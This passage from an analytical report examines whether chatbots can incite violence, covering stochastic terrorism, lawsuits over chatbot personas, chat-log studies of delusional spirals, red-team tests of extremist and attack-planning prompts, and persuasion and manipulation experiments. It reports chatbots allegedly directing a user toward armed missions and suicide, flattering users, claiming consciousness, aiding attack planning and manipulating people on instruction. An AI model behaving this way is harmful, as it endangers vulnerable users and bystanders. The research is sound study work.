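Cases also come to attention in a misleading way. After an attack, journalists and police search the attacker's history for a speaker who might have inspired him, and if he used media heavily, they will often find one. They do not search the histories of viewers who did nothing. Skepticblog's *Murder, Mass Die Offs, and the Meaning of Randomness* (2011), written after a mass shooting in Tucson, Arizona, compares this kind of error to public alarm over dead birds. About five billion birds die each year, but most people hear about them only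 when the media report many dying together.

### Studies of speech and violence

The best evidence that broadcasts can cause violence comes from settings where violence was common enough to measure. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott studied a radio station that urged Rwandans to kill Tutsis during the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked its signal in some villages, so he could compare villages whose reception differed for reasons unrelated to their politics. He attributed about 10% of participation in the killing to the broadcasts. But militias and officials were organising the killing, so the result may not apply to a lone attacker in a peaceful country.

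Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany and found that when anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks rose more in towns where more people used the site. The link was much weaker during internet and Facebook outages, which makes it hard to explain the attacks by local attitudes or national news alone. This pattern is closer to what the theory of stochastic terrorism predicts, although many of the crimes were much less serious than a mass killing.

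Research on individual terrorist attacks is less conclusive. Three researchers whom Angove cites examined the 2020 attack in Hanau, Germany, in which a gunman killed people at two shisha bars. The party Alternative für Deutschland had earlier campaigned to link such bars with crime. The researchers thought such statements could indirectly encourage lone attackers, but acknowledged that direct causality was hard to establish.

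Violence can also influence speech. In *Triggered*, De Kock and Hovy (2026) examined seven years of posts on two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynistic Incels, and on a mainstream news forum. For each of 36 events, most of them extremist attacks, they estimated what activity would have been without the event. Nine events brought a significant response on Stormfront, but only one did on Incels. The largest response followed a shooting in Oakland, California, after which the number of people posting each day on Stormfront rose by 41%.

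If hostile talk increases after an attack and another attack follows, the talk may look like the cause of the second attack when both were responses to the first. Small Wars Journal's *The Buffalo Shooter, Stochastic Terrorism, and How to Counter It* proposes a loop in which attacks attract media coverage and the coverage inspires more attacks. This is plausible, but it would make it even harder to work out how much any one speaker contributed.

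Researchers sometimes use Granger causality tests to check whether past values of one series help to forecast another. Using this method, de Kock and Hovy found that news coverage of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris helped to predict how much Stormfront users posted. As they point out, a third factor could affect both, so the test can show which change came first but not that it caused the other. They also did not test whether any of this activity led to attacks.

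### Intent and use against opponents

People who use the term disagree about whether the speaker must want violence. Amman and Meloy's 2021 article includes speakers who have no idea what effect they might have. G2Geek requires at least recklessness, which fits the ordinary sense of "terrorism" better. But a speaker is reckless only if he could have recognised the danger, which is hard to show when researchers cannot tell whether his words had any effect.

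If stochastic terrorism doesn't require intent, almost anyone who criticises a dangerous group could count as a stochastic terrorist. In 2012 Floyd Corkins tried to commit a mass killing at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian organisation. He chose it because the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, had listed it as anti-gay. Hamm and Spaaij present the case as an example of stochastic terrorism. Angove objects that, by this reasoning, people could become terrorists by truthfully describing a threat to themselves. Governments might use the label against journalists, minorities and protesters.

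Angove therefore suggests also requiring that the message that inspired the attack demonise the target falsely or misleadingly. He is particularly concerned with speech that portrays people as less than human. This condition would protect an accurate report about a violent organisation, but someone would have to decide what is true, which is often disputed in politics. Angove accepts this difficulty because he is offering a theory rather than a rule for police.

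His condition is more useful for deciding whom to blame than for establishing cause, since a true message may lead someone to kill while a false one may have no effect. Angove also warns against treating speakers as if they had an almost hypnotic power over their listeners. He prefers the term "stochastic violence", and wants researchers to examine the wider prejudices and conspiracy theories that give a speaker's words their force. That approach may well better explain how attackers come to hate their targets, but it makes the influence of any one message even harder to measure.

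### A different message for each person

An AI trying to incite violence could hold a million private conversations and tailor what it told each person to the grievances they had described. This fits the usual definition of stochastic terrorism poorly, because that definition requires mass communication, but small increases in risk would still add up across users.

Who carried out an attack would also depend less on chance. A broadcaster cannot see how each listener reacts, but an AI could learn from people's replies which of them were receptive and concentrate on those people. If it then urged one of them to attack a particular target, it would be directing that person, and the term "stochastic" would no longer apply.

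Investigators could learn much more from such conversations than from a broadcast, if someone kept the logs. G2Geek gives a fictional example in which al-Qaeda emails 1,000 people a link to a video calling for murder. Three hundred watch it, and 30 of them kill someone. Investigators who have the list of recipients can find the remaining suspects fairly easily. If al-Qaeda instead posts the video publicly and 300,000 people watch it, investigators have to search a far larger group.

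Chat logs would record what the AI wrote to each user and what the user wrote before and after. If a user described a detailed plan in his first message, the AI did not give him the idea, though it may have strengthened his resolve. If the AI named a target he had never mentioned and he later attacked it, that would be strong evidence that the AI influenced his choice. The logs still could not prove that he would have harmed nobody without the AI, and they would omit whatever he heard from friends or in other chats.

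Investigators could also use logs to find the missing comparison group. Companies often assign users at random to different versions of a product. If one version turned out to encourage violence, investigators could compare its users with the others, although nobody could ethically set up such a test. With half a million users in each group and the same one-in-a-million baseline, detecting a doubling of attacks would still take about 36 years. With 250 million in each group, it would take about a month, if investigators could match attackers to their accounts. They could also count something more common, such as statements of intent to hurt someone, but most people who make such statements never attack anyone.

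These advantages disappear if the company has deleted the logs or if someone runs the AI on a private computer that keeps none. Private messages are also harder to notice than a public speech, which anyone can examine after a single attack if the attacker cited it. If 50 users of the same chatbot attacked different targets and gave different motives, the police might have no reason to connect the cases or ask for the logs.

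## People who follow instructions from chatbot personas

Several recent attackers talked to a chatbot before they acted, some to look things up and others to confide in it. A few people seem to have taken orders from a chatbot persona, the character a chatbot presents in conversation, which a user may take for a person or a conscious being. These cases come closest to an AI directing violence from a distance, but they are also the rarest, and much of the evidence about them comes from one side of a lawsuit.

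### Sources of information and confidants

Most of the known attackers used a chatbot to get information. A US Army Special Forces soldier consulted ChatGPT before he blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas on New Year's Day 2025. The man who bombed the Palm Springs fertility clinic used a chatbot to research explosives. A 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, used ChatGPT during six months of preparation before stabbing three classmates. *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (Varga, 2026) describes another 16-year-old, in Israel, who asked a chatbot about methods before trying to stab police officers.

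In these cases the attacker seems to have chosen the aim and asked the questions. The chatbot may have saved him time, but he could have found some of the answers elsewhere. The Palm Springs bomber's moral doctrine is enough to explain his choice of target without any influence from a chatbot. The Pirkkala case is harder to judge because six months is long enough for a conversation to affect someone's resolve.

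A confidant can make a grievance or a suspicion seem reasonable. Lawsuits against OpenAI claim that ChatGPT did this for the attacker in the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and one complaint calls it the attacker's "trusted confidante, collaborator and ally". O'Brien (2026), in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, reports a similar suit by the heirs of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her in 2025. The heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. Both claims could be true even if the chatbot never told anyone to attack, because someone who comes to believe that a relative is plotting against him may turn violent without being told to.

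### Gavalas v. Google

On 4 March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old Florida man who had killed himself five months earlier, sued Google in a federal court in California. His complaint alleges that Google's chatbot, Gemini, sent his son on armed missions and then encouraged his suicide.

Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for help with writing, shopping and travel plans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit alleges Google chatbot was behind a user’s delusions and death* (2026). He tried its voice mode that month, then paid $250 a month for a version with a more powerful model. His family alleges that Gemini then adopted a persona he had never asked for. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that Gemini allegedly spoke as though it could influence real-world events, such as by deflecting asteroids, and called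 him its husband and king.

ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* quotes the complaint, which alleges that Gemini convinced him it was "a fully-sentient ASI" (artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human). He allegedly came to believe that he had to lead a war to free it from "digital captivity". Gemini also allegedly told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

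According to the complaint, Gavalas armed himself with knives on 29 September 2025 and went to a storage facility near Miami airport, where Gemini had allegedly told him a truck would bring a humanoid robot to serve as its body. He was supposed to intercept the truck and cause a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy the vehicle, the records and any witnesses, but no truck came. Two days later he went back and tried to get into a room where Gemini allegedly said its body was, but this also failed. The complaint also alleges a mission against Google's chief executive. Gemini then allegedly told Gavalas that he could join it by dying, and he killed himself on 2 October.

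Google described the conversation as fantasy role-playing and said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. The complaint alleges that when he once asked whether they were role-playing, Gemini said no. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can give a hotline number in one reply and return to the story in the next. Telling Gavalas that he was talking to an AI would also have done little to correct him, because he already believed that. His mistake, according to his family, was thinking that the AI was conscious and in love with him.

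The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* notes that the complaint doesn't include full transcripts. Without them, it's unclear whether Gavalas or Gemini first mentioned the captivity, the robot and the truck, and therefore how far Gemini directed him.

Press accounts also differ on why nobody died near the airport. The headline of O'Brien's report says Gavalas "resisted" the call for an attack, while the Los Angeles Times says he did not go through with it because the truck never appeared. The second version is more worrying, since it suggests that the attack failed only because the truck Gemini had sent him after did not exist.

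In May 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) reports that in July the company also argued that the First Amendment's protection extends beyond speakers. The court had not yet ruled on the motion, and no court had tested the family's allegations.

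A federal judge in Florida had considered a similar defence in 2025, in a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. ABC News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's messages, which is close to Google's argument. Her ruling does not bind the California court.

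If the allegations are accurate, a persona got a man to travel armed to a real place and prepare to hurt strangers. This would not show that Gemini wanted to escape. A language model can write a captive AI's lines, just as it can write a pirate's, because they fit the story so far. Gavalas would still count as a knowing ally in intention, since he believed he was helping an AI free itself.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

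In 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged about 5,000 messages with a persona on Replika, an AI companion app. Allen writes in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (2025) that Chail talked to it for several weeks. Over six weeks, that would be about 120 messages a day.

Chail presented the attack as revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which troops under British command killed Indian civilians. He also imagined himself as a *Star Wars* villain. He saw the persona as his partner and an angel he would rejoin after death, much as Gavalas allegedly expected to join Gemini.

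Chail's chatbot seems to have gone along with him more than it commanded him. Allen calls it "overly pliant" and says it allegedly indulged his fantasy, which makes it more like a confidant than Gemini as described in the Gavalas complaint. In December 2025 Allen considered this the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalise himself towards political violence, though a case in the French courts suggested something similar.

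### How a delusional spiral develops

Gavalas's alleged decline resembles a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's agreement strengthen each other. In simplified form, a spiral has five steps:

- The user mentions an unusual idea, for example that the chatbot is conscious.
- The chatbot agrees and may praise him for noticing.
- It elaborates on the idea. It might tell him that his questions woke it up and that its developer is hiding the truth.
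- He spends more time with the chatbot and less with people who might disagree. When a friend objects, he tells the chatbot, which explains the objection away.
- He acts on the belief, perhaps by leaving his job or confronting a supposed enemy.

Real cases can skip a step or follow a different order. Someone may be lonely long before he mentions any strange idea, for instance.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It examines the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and the press had already covered some of them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as those in which a user expresses a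 delusion, and had another language model label the logs. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched those of the majority of human raters about 78% of the time.

There is good evidence that chatbots agree with users and elaborate on their ideas. The paper reports in one place that over 80% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in another that over 70% were. Both figures overstate the problem, because the measure includes summarising what the user has said, which any good listener does. It is more telling that 37.5% of the messages gave grand significance to the user or his ideas. In 21.2%, the chatbot claimed or implied that it was conscious.

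Affection seems to have been part of the pattern too. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was conscious. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may become more affectionate.

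The logs contain less evidence about isolation, because they don't record which friends a user stopped seeing. They also contain little about violence, since users expressed violent thoughts in only 82 messages. Chatbots discouraged violence after 16.7% of those messages. The paper's introduction says chatbots encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases, but a later passage gives 17%. The lower figure may be a mistake, because it matches the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence.

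In one exchange, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then take revenge if he still wanted to. This may have delayed an attack, but the chatbot also treated the girlfriend as real and revenge as an option.

### How agreement can mislead a rational user

Moore and colleagues cite a simulation study by Kartik Chandra and others, *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. An ideal Bayesian revises his beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, so the title implies that people who are neither gullible nor ill could also fall into a spiral.

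Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that he has made a great scientific discovery. He assumes that a chatbot would agree with him 80% of the time if he were right and 20% of the time if he were wrong, so each agreeing reply multiplies his odds by four. He starts at odds of 1 to 99, and after n agreeing replies his odds are 4^n to 99. Five replies bring him to 91% confidence. But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, its replies are not evidence that he is right, and he should have stayed at 1%.

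A warning about sycophancy helps a user only if he correctly judges how sycophantic the chatbot is. Suppose he believes half the replies are automatic agreement and the other half are honest. He expects the chatbot to agree 90% of the time if he is right and 60% if he is wrong. Each agreeing reply therefore multiplies the odds he gives to being right by 1.5, so the chatbot still convinces him, though it takes longer.

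| Agreeing replies | He trusts the chatbot | He thinks half its replies are automatic | He knows it always agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 91% | 7% | 1% |
| 10 | Over 99% | 37% | 1% |
| 15 | Over 99% | 82% | 1% |

The example assumes that he treats every reply as an independent opinion. A more careful person would realise that 15 replies from one chatbot are closer to one opinion repeated. The example also suggests why isolation matters. If he trusted a friend as much as he trusts the chatbot, the friend's disagreement would cancel only one agreeing reply, so someone who chats all day would need to hear a lot of disagreement to offset the chatbot's replies.

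This kind of model explains how a belief can grow, but not why it would lead anyone to violence. A man who wrongly believes he has made a discovery in physics is more likely to write to physicists about it than to become violent.

### Users who try to protect a persona

Many of the 19 users worried that someone would erase "their" chatbot. They devised rituals and coded messages to carry its memory from one conversation to another and to check that it was still the same. One user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite the developer's safeguards, then pasted the result into several conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot claimed that the text had caused "emergent behavior".

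People like this might be useful to a misaligned AI trying to survive, because they will work around its developer's controls for its sake. But in this case the user asked for the text first, and nothing suggests that the chatbot had a lasting goal of its own. The text could make another conversation sound familiar, but it could not copy the model, which stayed on the company's computers.

A persona could also spread without any AI intending it. If one description of a character prompts users to save and share it and another does not, the first will become more common, as a chain letter does. The persona's spread would therefore be weak evidence that any AI had planned it.

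People who fear for a chatbot can become angry at its developer. Moore and colleagues think such fears contributed to some users' delusions about AI companies, including one user's belief that OpenAI was committing genocide. The alleged mission against Google's chief executive fits this pattern. Someone who believes a company is holding his partner captive has a reason to attack particular people, even if he has no wish to harm society as a whole.

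### Varga's five mechanisms

Michael Varga, who designs counterterrorism training for US law enforcement, argues that a chatbot can be an environment that shapes someone's intentions as well as a tool. He proposes five ways this could happen:

- Through sycophantic validation, a chatbot endorses a grievance that family or friends might have challenged.
- Parasocial bonding is an attachment to something that cannot return it. Varga compares the chatbot's role to that of an intelligence handler who wins an agent's trust.
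- In incremental normalisation, each conversation starts where the last one ended, so extreme statements gradually come to seem ordinary.
- Invisibility means that the process happens in private, where people who might intervene cannot see it.
- Perceived autonomy of beliefs means that the user thinks he reached his conclusions alone, because the chatbot repeats his own language and reasoning back to him.

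Varga founded a company that built a platform for monitoring people's conversations with AI, so he has a commercial interest in claiming that existing methods miss a threat. He acknowledges that some of the mechanisms extend older theories to a new setting and that the recent cases do not prove a single causal pathway.

The chat logs fit the first two mechanisms well. Invisibility is a better explanation for why nobody stops a person than for why he changes, and the companies can see conversations that relatives and police cannot. Google's systems allegedly flagged Gavalas's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content.

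Perceived autonomy, a person's belief that their decisions are their own, applies better to people who use a chatbot as a confidant than to those who follow a persona. Chail and, according to the complaint, Gavalas saw the persona as a separate being. In principle, a relative or counsellor could therefore argue against it as an outside influence, although the person might love it.

### Prior illness and the users who come to no harm

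These people might have become deluded or violent without a chatbot. Chail had mental health problems. The Gavalas family's lawyer says Gavalas had no history of mental illness, but the Miami Herald reports that his wife wanted a divorce and that he faced a domestic violence charge. A person with no earlier diagnosis can also become psychotic. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses for their participants and no comparison group of people who had chatted as much and stayed well.

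A delusion about AI is not in itself evidence that AI caused it. A 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed in an "influencing machine", with parts such as invisible wires connected to the bed. But those patients had to imagine every detail themselves, whereas a chatbot can add new details to a delusion within seconds.

As with Byron Williams, the Glenn Beck viewer, the case for causation is strongest when it concerns the details of what someone did. If the Gavalas complaint is accurate, Gavalas's choice of storage facility is hard to explain without Gemini. It is less clear that Gemini caused the delusion itself, since distress or illness might have produced a different one anyway.

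Very few users become violent. The company behind Replika reported more than 40 million users in 2025, and Allen knew of only one confirmed case like Chail's on any app. Chatbots can also help some people. In one randomised trial, people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. But a low average risk doesn't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people.

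The number of users who become delusional is harder to estimate. Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were "affective", which covers emotional support, advice and companionship. Most such use is ordinary. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of mental health problems such as suicidal intentions, but the chatbot may not have caused those problems. General collections of chats are also of limited help. *DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark that measures chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, notes that they miss the long exchanges and emotional patterns that matter. A review of psychiatrists' notes found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role, but it missed anyone who was not seeing a psychiatrist or had not mentioned the chatbot.

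### How these people differ from members of the Com

Gavalas was 36, and the four participants in the chat-log study who gave personal details were between 30 and 55. The median age at arrest for Com members is 19. Chail was also 19, but the reports on him and Gavalas don't connect either man to the Com.

Their motives differ even more. Of the 19 users, nine had developed pseudoscientific theories, nine had discussed AI consciousness with the chatbot, and most had expressed romantic interest in it. They seem to have wanted love or a sense of importance, and there is no sign that Chail or Gavalas wanted society to collapse. Gavalas allegedly prepared to kill witnesses out of devotion to one supposed being, not hatred of people in general.

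A persona cannot by itself provide the audience that a 764 member needs to earn clout. Loneliness is the clearest similarity between 764 members and people who follow instructions from chatbot personas. A teenager as isolated as Cameron Finnigan, the British 764 member, might well become attached to a chatbot. That attachment could draw him away from the group, or he could present the chatbot's suggestions to the group as his own.

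## What tests show about AI persuasion and extremist talk

Researchers have posed as people with hateful or violent ideas and scored chatbots' replies, because individual cases cannot show how chatbots usually respond to such people. Others have run experiments to see whether talking to an AI changes volunteers' minds. Testing whether a chatbot can push someone drawn to violence into committing it would be unethical, so the evidence on that question is indirect.

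### How chatbots answer people with extremist views

*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), an ISD study supported by a grant from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested ten chatbots. Analysts posed as users with antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant ideas. On each theme, they played someone curious, someone already convinced and someone who wanted to act. Two analysts each held a ten-prompt conversation with every chatbot for each combination of theme and role, which produced 180 replies per chatbot and 1,800 in total. They scored each reply from one (no risk) to five (critical risk), with four meaning that it clearly reinforced a harmful belief or hostility.

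| Chatbot | Type | Replies scoring four or more, out of 180 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 162 | 4.2 |
| Nomi | Companion | 22 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 | General | 14 | 1.9 |
| Replika | Companion | 6 | 2.2 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 5 | 1.6 |
| Llama (Meta AI) | General | 3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 2 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4 | General | 2 | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | General | 0 | 1.4 |
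| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 0 | 1.1 |

Arya, which belongs to Gab, a social network popular with the far right, often added conspiracy theories that the analyst had not mentioned. Its few protective replies came when the analyst raised violence. The nine mainstream chatbots together gave 54 high-risk replies out of 1,620, or one in 30. These mostly endorsed conspiracy theories and rarely encouraged violence outright.

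ISD concluded that companion apps, which simulate friendship or romance, carry more risk than general chatbots. The average scores support this, but ISD tested only three companions, and Nomi alone gave two thirds of their high-risk replies. Another companion, Character.ai, did better than the general chatbot Gemini on both measures. ISD also set up the companions as "edgy" and "judgement-free" friends, which may have made them more agreeable than they are by default.

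The average score of the mainstream chatbots rose from 1.6 on the first reply to 2.1 on the tenth. About half of this increase came from Nomi and Replika, while Claude's score did not change. In one conversation, Nomi rejected misogynistic claims at first but had adopted them by the end. The rise is consistent with a delusional spiral, but the method may have exaggerated it. Analysts could depart from the script to press a chatbot further when it accepted a harmful idea, so the chatbots most prone to accepting such ideas probably faced the hardest questions.

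The chatbots did not become more careful when the supposed user wanted to act. Mainstream systems averaged 1.8 with the curious user, 1.6 with the convinced one and 1.7 with the one considering action. The user considering action received detailed guidance or sources of support in 36% of replies, compared with 45% for the curious user. This is worrying because a person close to violence most needs to be challenged.

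The study measured what chatbots wrote, not how the replies affected people. The analysts were not at risk of believing the replies, and Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data connecting such conversations to real-world action. Ten prompts also make a short conversation compared with the roughly 5,000 messages Jaswant Singh Chail exchanged with his Replika persona.

More importantly for NVE, none of the study's three themes involved a wish for destruction itself. Developers have had years to train models to recognise antisemitism, and the mainstream chatbots challenged it more often than the other two forms of hatred. A user who hates everyone, or who wants to impress a 764 chat, doesn't name a protected group or repeat a familiar conspiracy theory. Chatbots might be less likely to recognise such messages as extremist, or they might treat them as signs of a mental health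 crisis, but the study cannot show which.

### Requests for help with an attack

In late 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, used accounts for fictional 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland to ask ten chatbots for help planning an attack, and collected 720 responses. According to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), eight of the ten gave some help, including information about weapons and the layout of possible targets. One chatbot ended a reply by wishing the user a happy and safe shooting. Claude refused most of the requests.

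"Eight of the ten" counts chatbots, so it does not mean that 80% of the responses were harmful. The test also began with a user who already wanted to attack someone, so it shows that many chatbots could give an attacker information, as in the Pirkkala school stabbing, but not that they could give anyone the idea of attacking.

Most of the models in these tests are out of date. Since ISD's test, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic Claude Sonnet 5.5, xAI Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek its V4 series, while Meta has replaced Llama with Muse Spark. CCDH's test is even older. An earlier CCDH experiment suggests that newer models aren't necessarily safer. Its researchers, again posing as 13-year-olds, asked ChatGPT about subjects such as self-harm and getting drunk, and found harmful content in 43% of responses. OpenAI said that the next version, GPT-5, was safer, but when CCDH asked it the same questions,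 the figure rose to 53%.

### Jonathan Hall and the "terrorist chatbot"

Some people have worried more about chatbots that extremists might build to recruit others than about ordinary chatbots. Jonathan Hall, who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws until November 2026, ran a small experiment to see whether such chatbots existed. LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* (2024) reports that he posed as an ordinary member of the public on Character.ai, where users can create personas for others to talk to. The news site DIGIT adds that one persona claimed to be a senior leader of Islamic State and tried to recruit him. Hall also made an "Osama bin Laden" chatbot, which was soon deleted.

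A GNET article called the experiment "crude but telling". The experiment showed that a chatbot could produce a recruiter's lines and that the site had not stopped someone from publishing such a chatbot. But Hall knew he was talking to a chatbot and was not at risk of joining Islamic State. The persona also had no organisation behind it, so a willing recruit would have had no group to join.

In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, a report to Parliament, Hall (2025) considered seven ways terrorists might use generative AI and called chatbot radicalisation "the most difficult problem". The difficulty is partly legal, because only people can commit terrorism offences, and when a chatbot encourages an attack, it may be hard to find a person who intended it to. Hall thought AI might instead eventually have its greatest effect by spreading conspiracy theories, grievances and hostility between groups,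 but that the link between this and any particular attack would be too indirect for terrorism law.

The John O'Groat Journal's *Terror laws watchdog warns of risk posed by extremists using AI* quotes Hall as saying that terrorist chatbots already exist, "presented as fun and satirical models". Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’* reports his view that the threat remained theoretical without more evidence of use in practice. A chatbot can promote terrorism without having persuaded a terrorist, so the two statements are consistent.

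In *You Talkin’ to Me?*, Allen (2025) argues that a vulnerable person is more likely to be radicalised by an ordinary chatbot that reflects his ideas back to him. The cases in the previous section support this, since Chail and the others used commercial products that nobody had designed to recruit terrorists. Allen thinks the danger may be greater for people drawn to nihilistic violence. He cites the extremism researcher Matt Kriner, who says would-be attackers have made and talked to chatbots based on the Columbine school shooters. But thousands of people, many of them probably curious, have chatted with personas of murderers, and Allen sees no general link between these chats and violence.

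Allen also mentions a claim directly relevant to 764. In September 2025, FBI director Kash Patel told senators that people in nihilistic networks were releasing chatbots because these could "do the work faster and quicker than humans". If Patel was right, some groups have already automated part of their extorters' work. Allen advises caution because the FBI had published nothing about such investigations and it was unclear whom Patel was including.

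### Experiments in changing people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. The researchers published their plans in advance and ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in participants' ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

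| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Thirteen practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Practice against the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
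| AI | Instructions to provide information | About 13 |

None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI, even though the best in most groups could win £1,000 and the debaters had chosen the topics.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to about the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were very poor at noticing false ones.

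An AI posing as a human would have to give up the speed that made it better than the experts, because a supposed teenager who posted 300 words of argument in a group chat in under a second would quickly look suspicious. The AI would still be about as persuasive as a trained debater and could talk to thousands of people at once.

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the proposals. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The follow-up did not test whether the change would last if people had repeated conversations, as someone attached to a chatbot normally would.

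AI can move people towards or away from conspiracy theories. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies by Thomas Costello and others. In the 2024 study, conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and there was still an effect two months later. In the other, a 2026 preprint, conversations with an AI increased such beliefs. A chatbot's influence therefore depends heavily on what someone has instructed or trained it to argue, and either a recruiter or a counsellor could use the same method.

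### Tests of manipulation

Unlike persuasion with facts, manipulation tries to bypass a person's ability to reason, for example by misleading or frightening them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Most of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind, the model's developer.

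In one version, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the same goal without mentioning manipulation and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group of participants read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. Afterwards, all participants stated an opinion and decided whether to make commitments based on it, including one involving money.

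The model manipulated people when told to, changing both their beliefs and their behaviour. Results differed between subjects and countries, so a test on health advice in Britain may be of little use for judging extremist talk elsewhere. The model's use of manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, so a company that only counts such techniques in its model's replies could misjudge the danger.

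Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of success counts everyone who changed their mind, including people convinced by an honest argument. Comparing the model to information cards also mixes the effect of manipulation with the effect of having a conversation. It is better to compare the model's results with and without instructions to manipulate.

### From an opinion to a violent act

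Hackenburg's fourth experiment measured donations, which are a harder test of persuasion than a survey answer that costs nothing to change and can be changed back the next day. Participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

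That is an impressive result for the AI, but the sum was small and most people approve of helping children. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers, so most of its advantage seems to have come from larger gifts. When the participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

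An AI that moves someone 13 points towards a policy may not even get them to donate or sign a petition for it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and in which conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

Violence is much further removed from what these experiments measured. An attacker risks prison or death, has to overcome a strong reluctance to hurt people, and may have to keep his resolve for days while he prepares. Facts about housing policy might change a person's view of housing, but no comparable set of facts would make an ordinary person want to stab a stranger. In the Swedish cases, the attackers described threats, belonging and an audience, none of which the experiments tested.

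The experiments also measure average effects, while someone trying to cause violence needs only a few unusual people. A chatbot could have a large effect on one user and almost none on most others, and these studies are much too small to detect such a person. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each person has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. If an AI raised that chance a hundredfold for all 6,923 of Hackenburg's participants, the expected number of attacks that year would be about 0.7, with a 50% chance of none.

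The fading of the effects is only partly reassuring for the same reason. An attack can happen within hours of a conversation, while an election campaign needs its supporters to stay convinced until they vote. The follow-ups came months later, so they do not show how strong the effect was the next day.

### The agent that invented supporters

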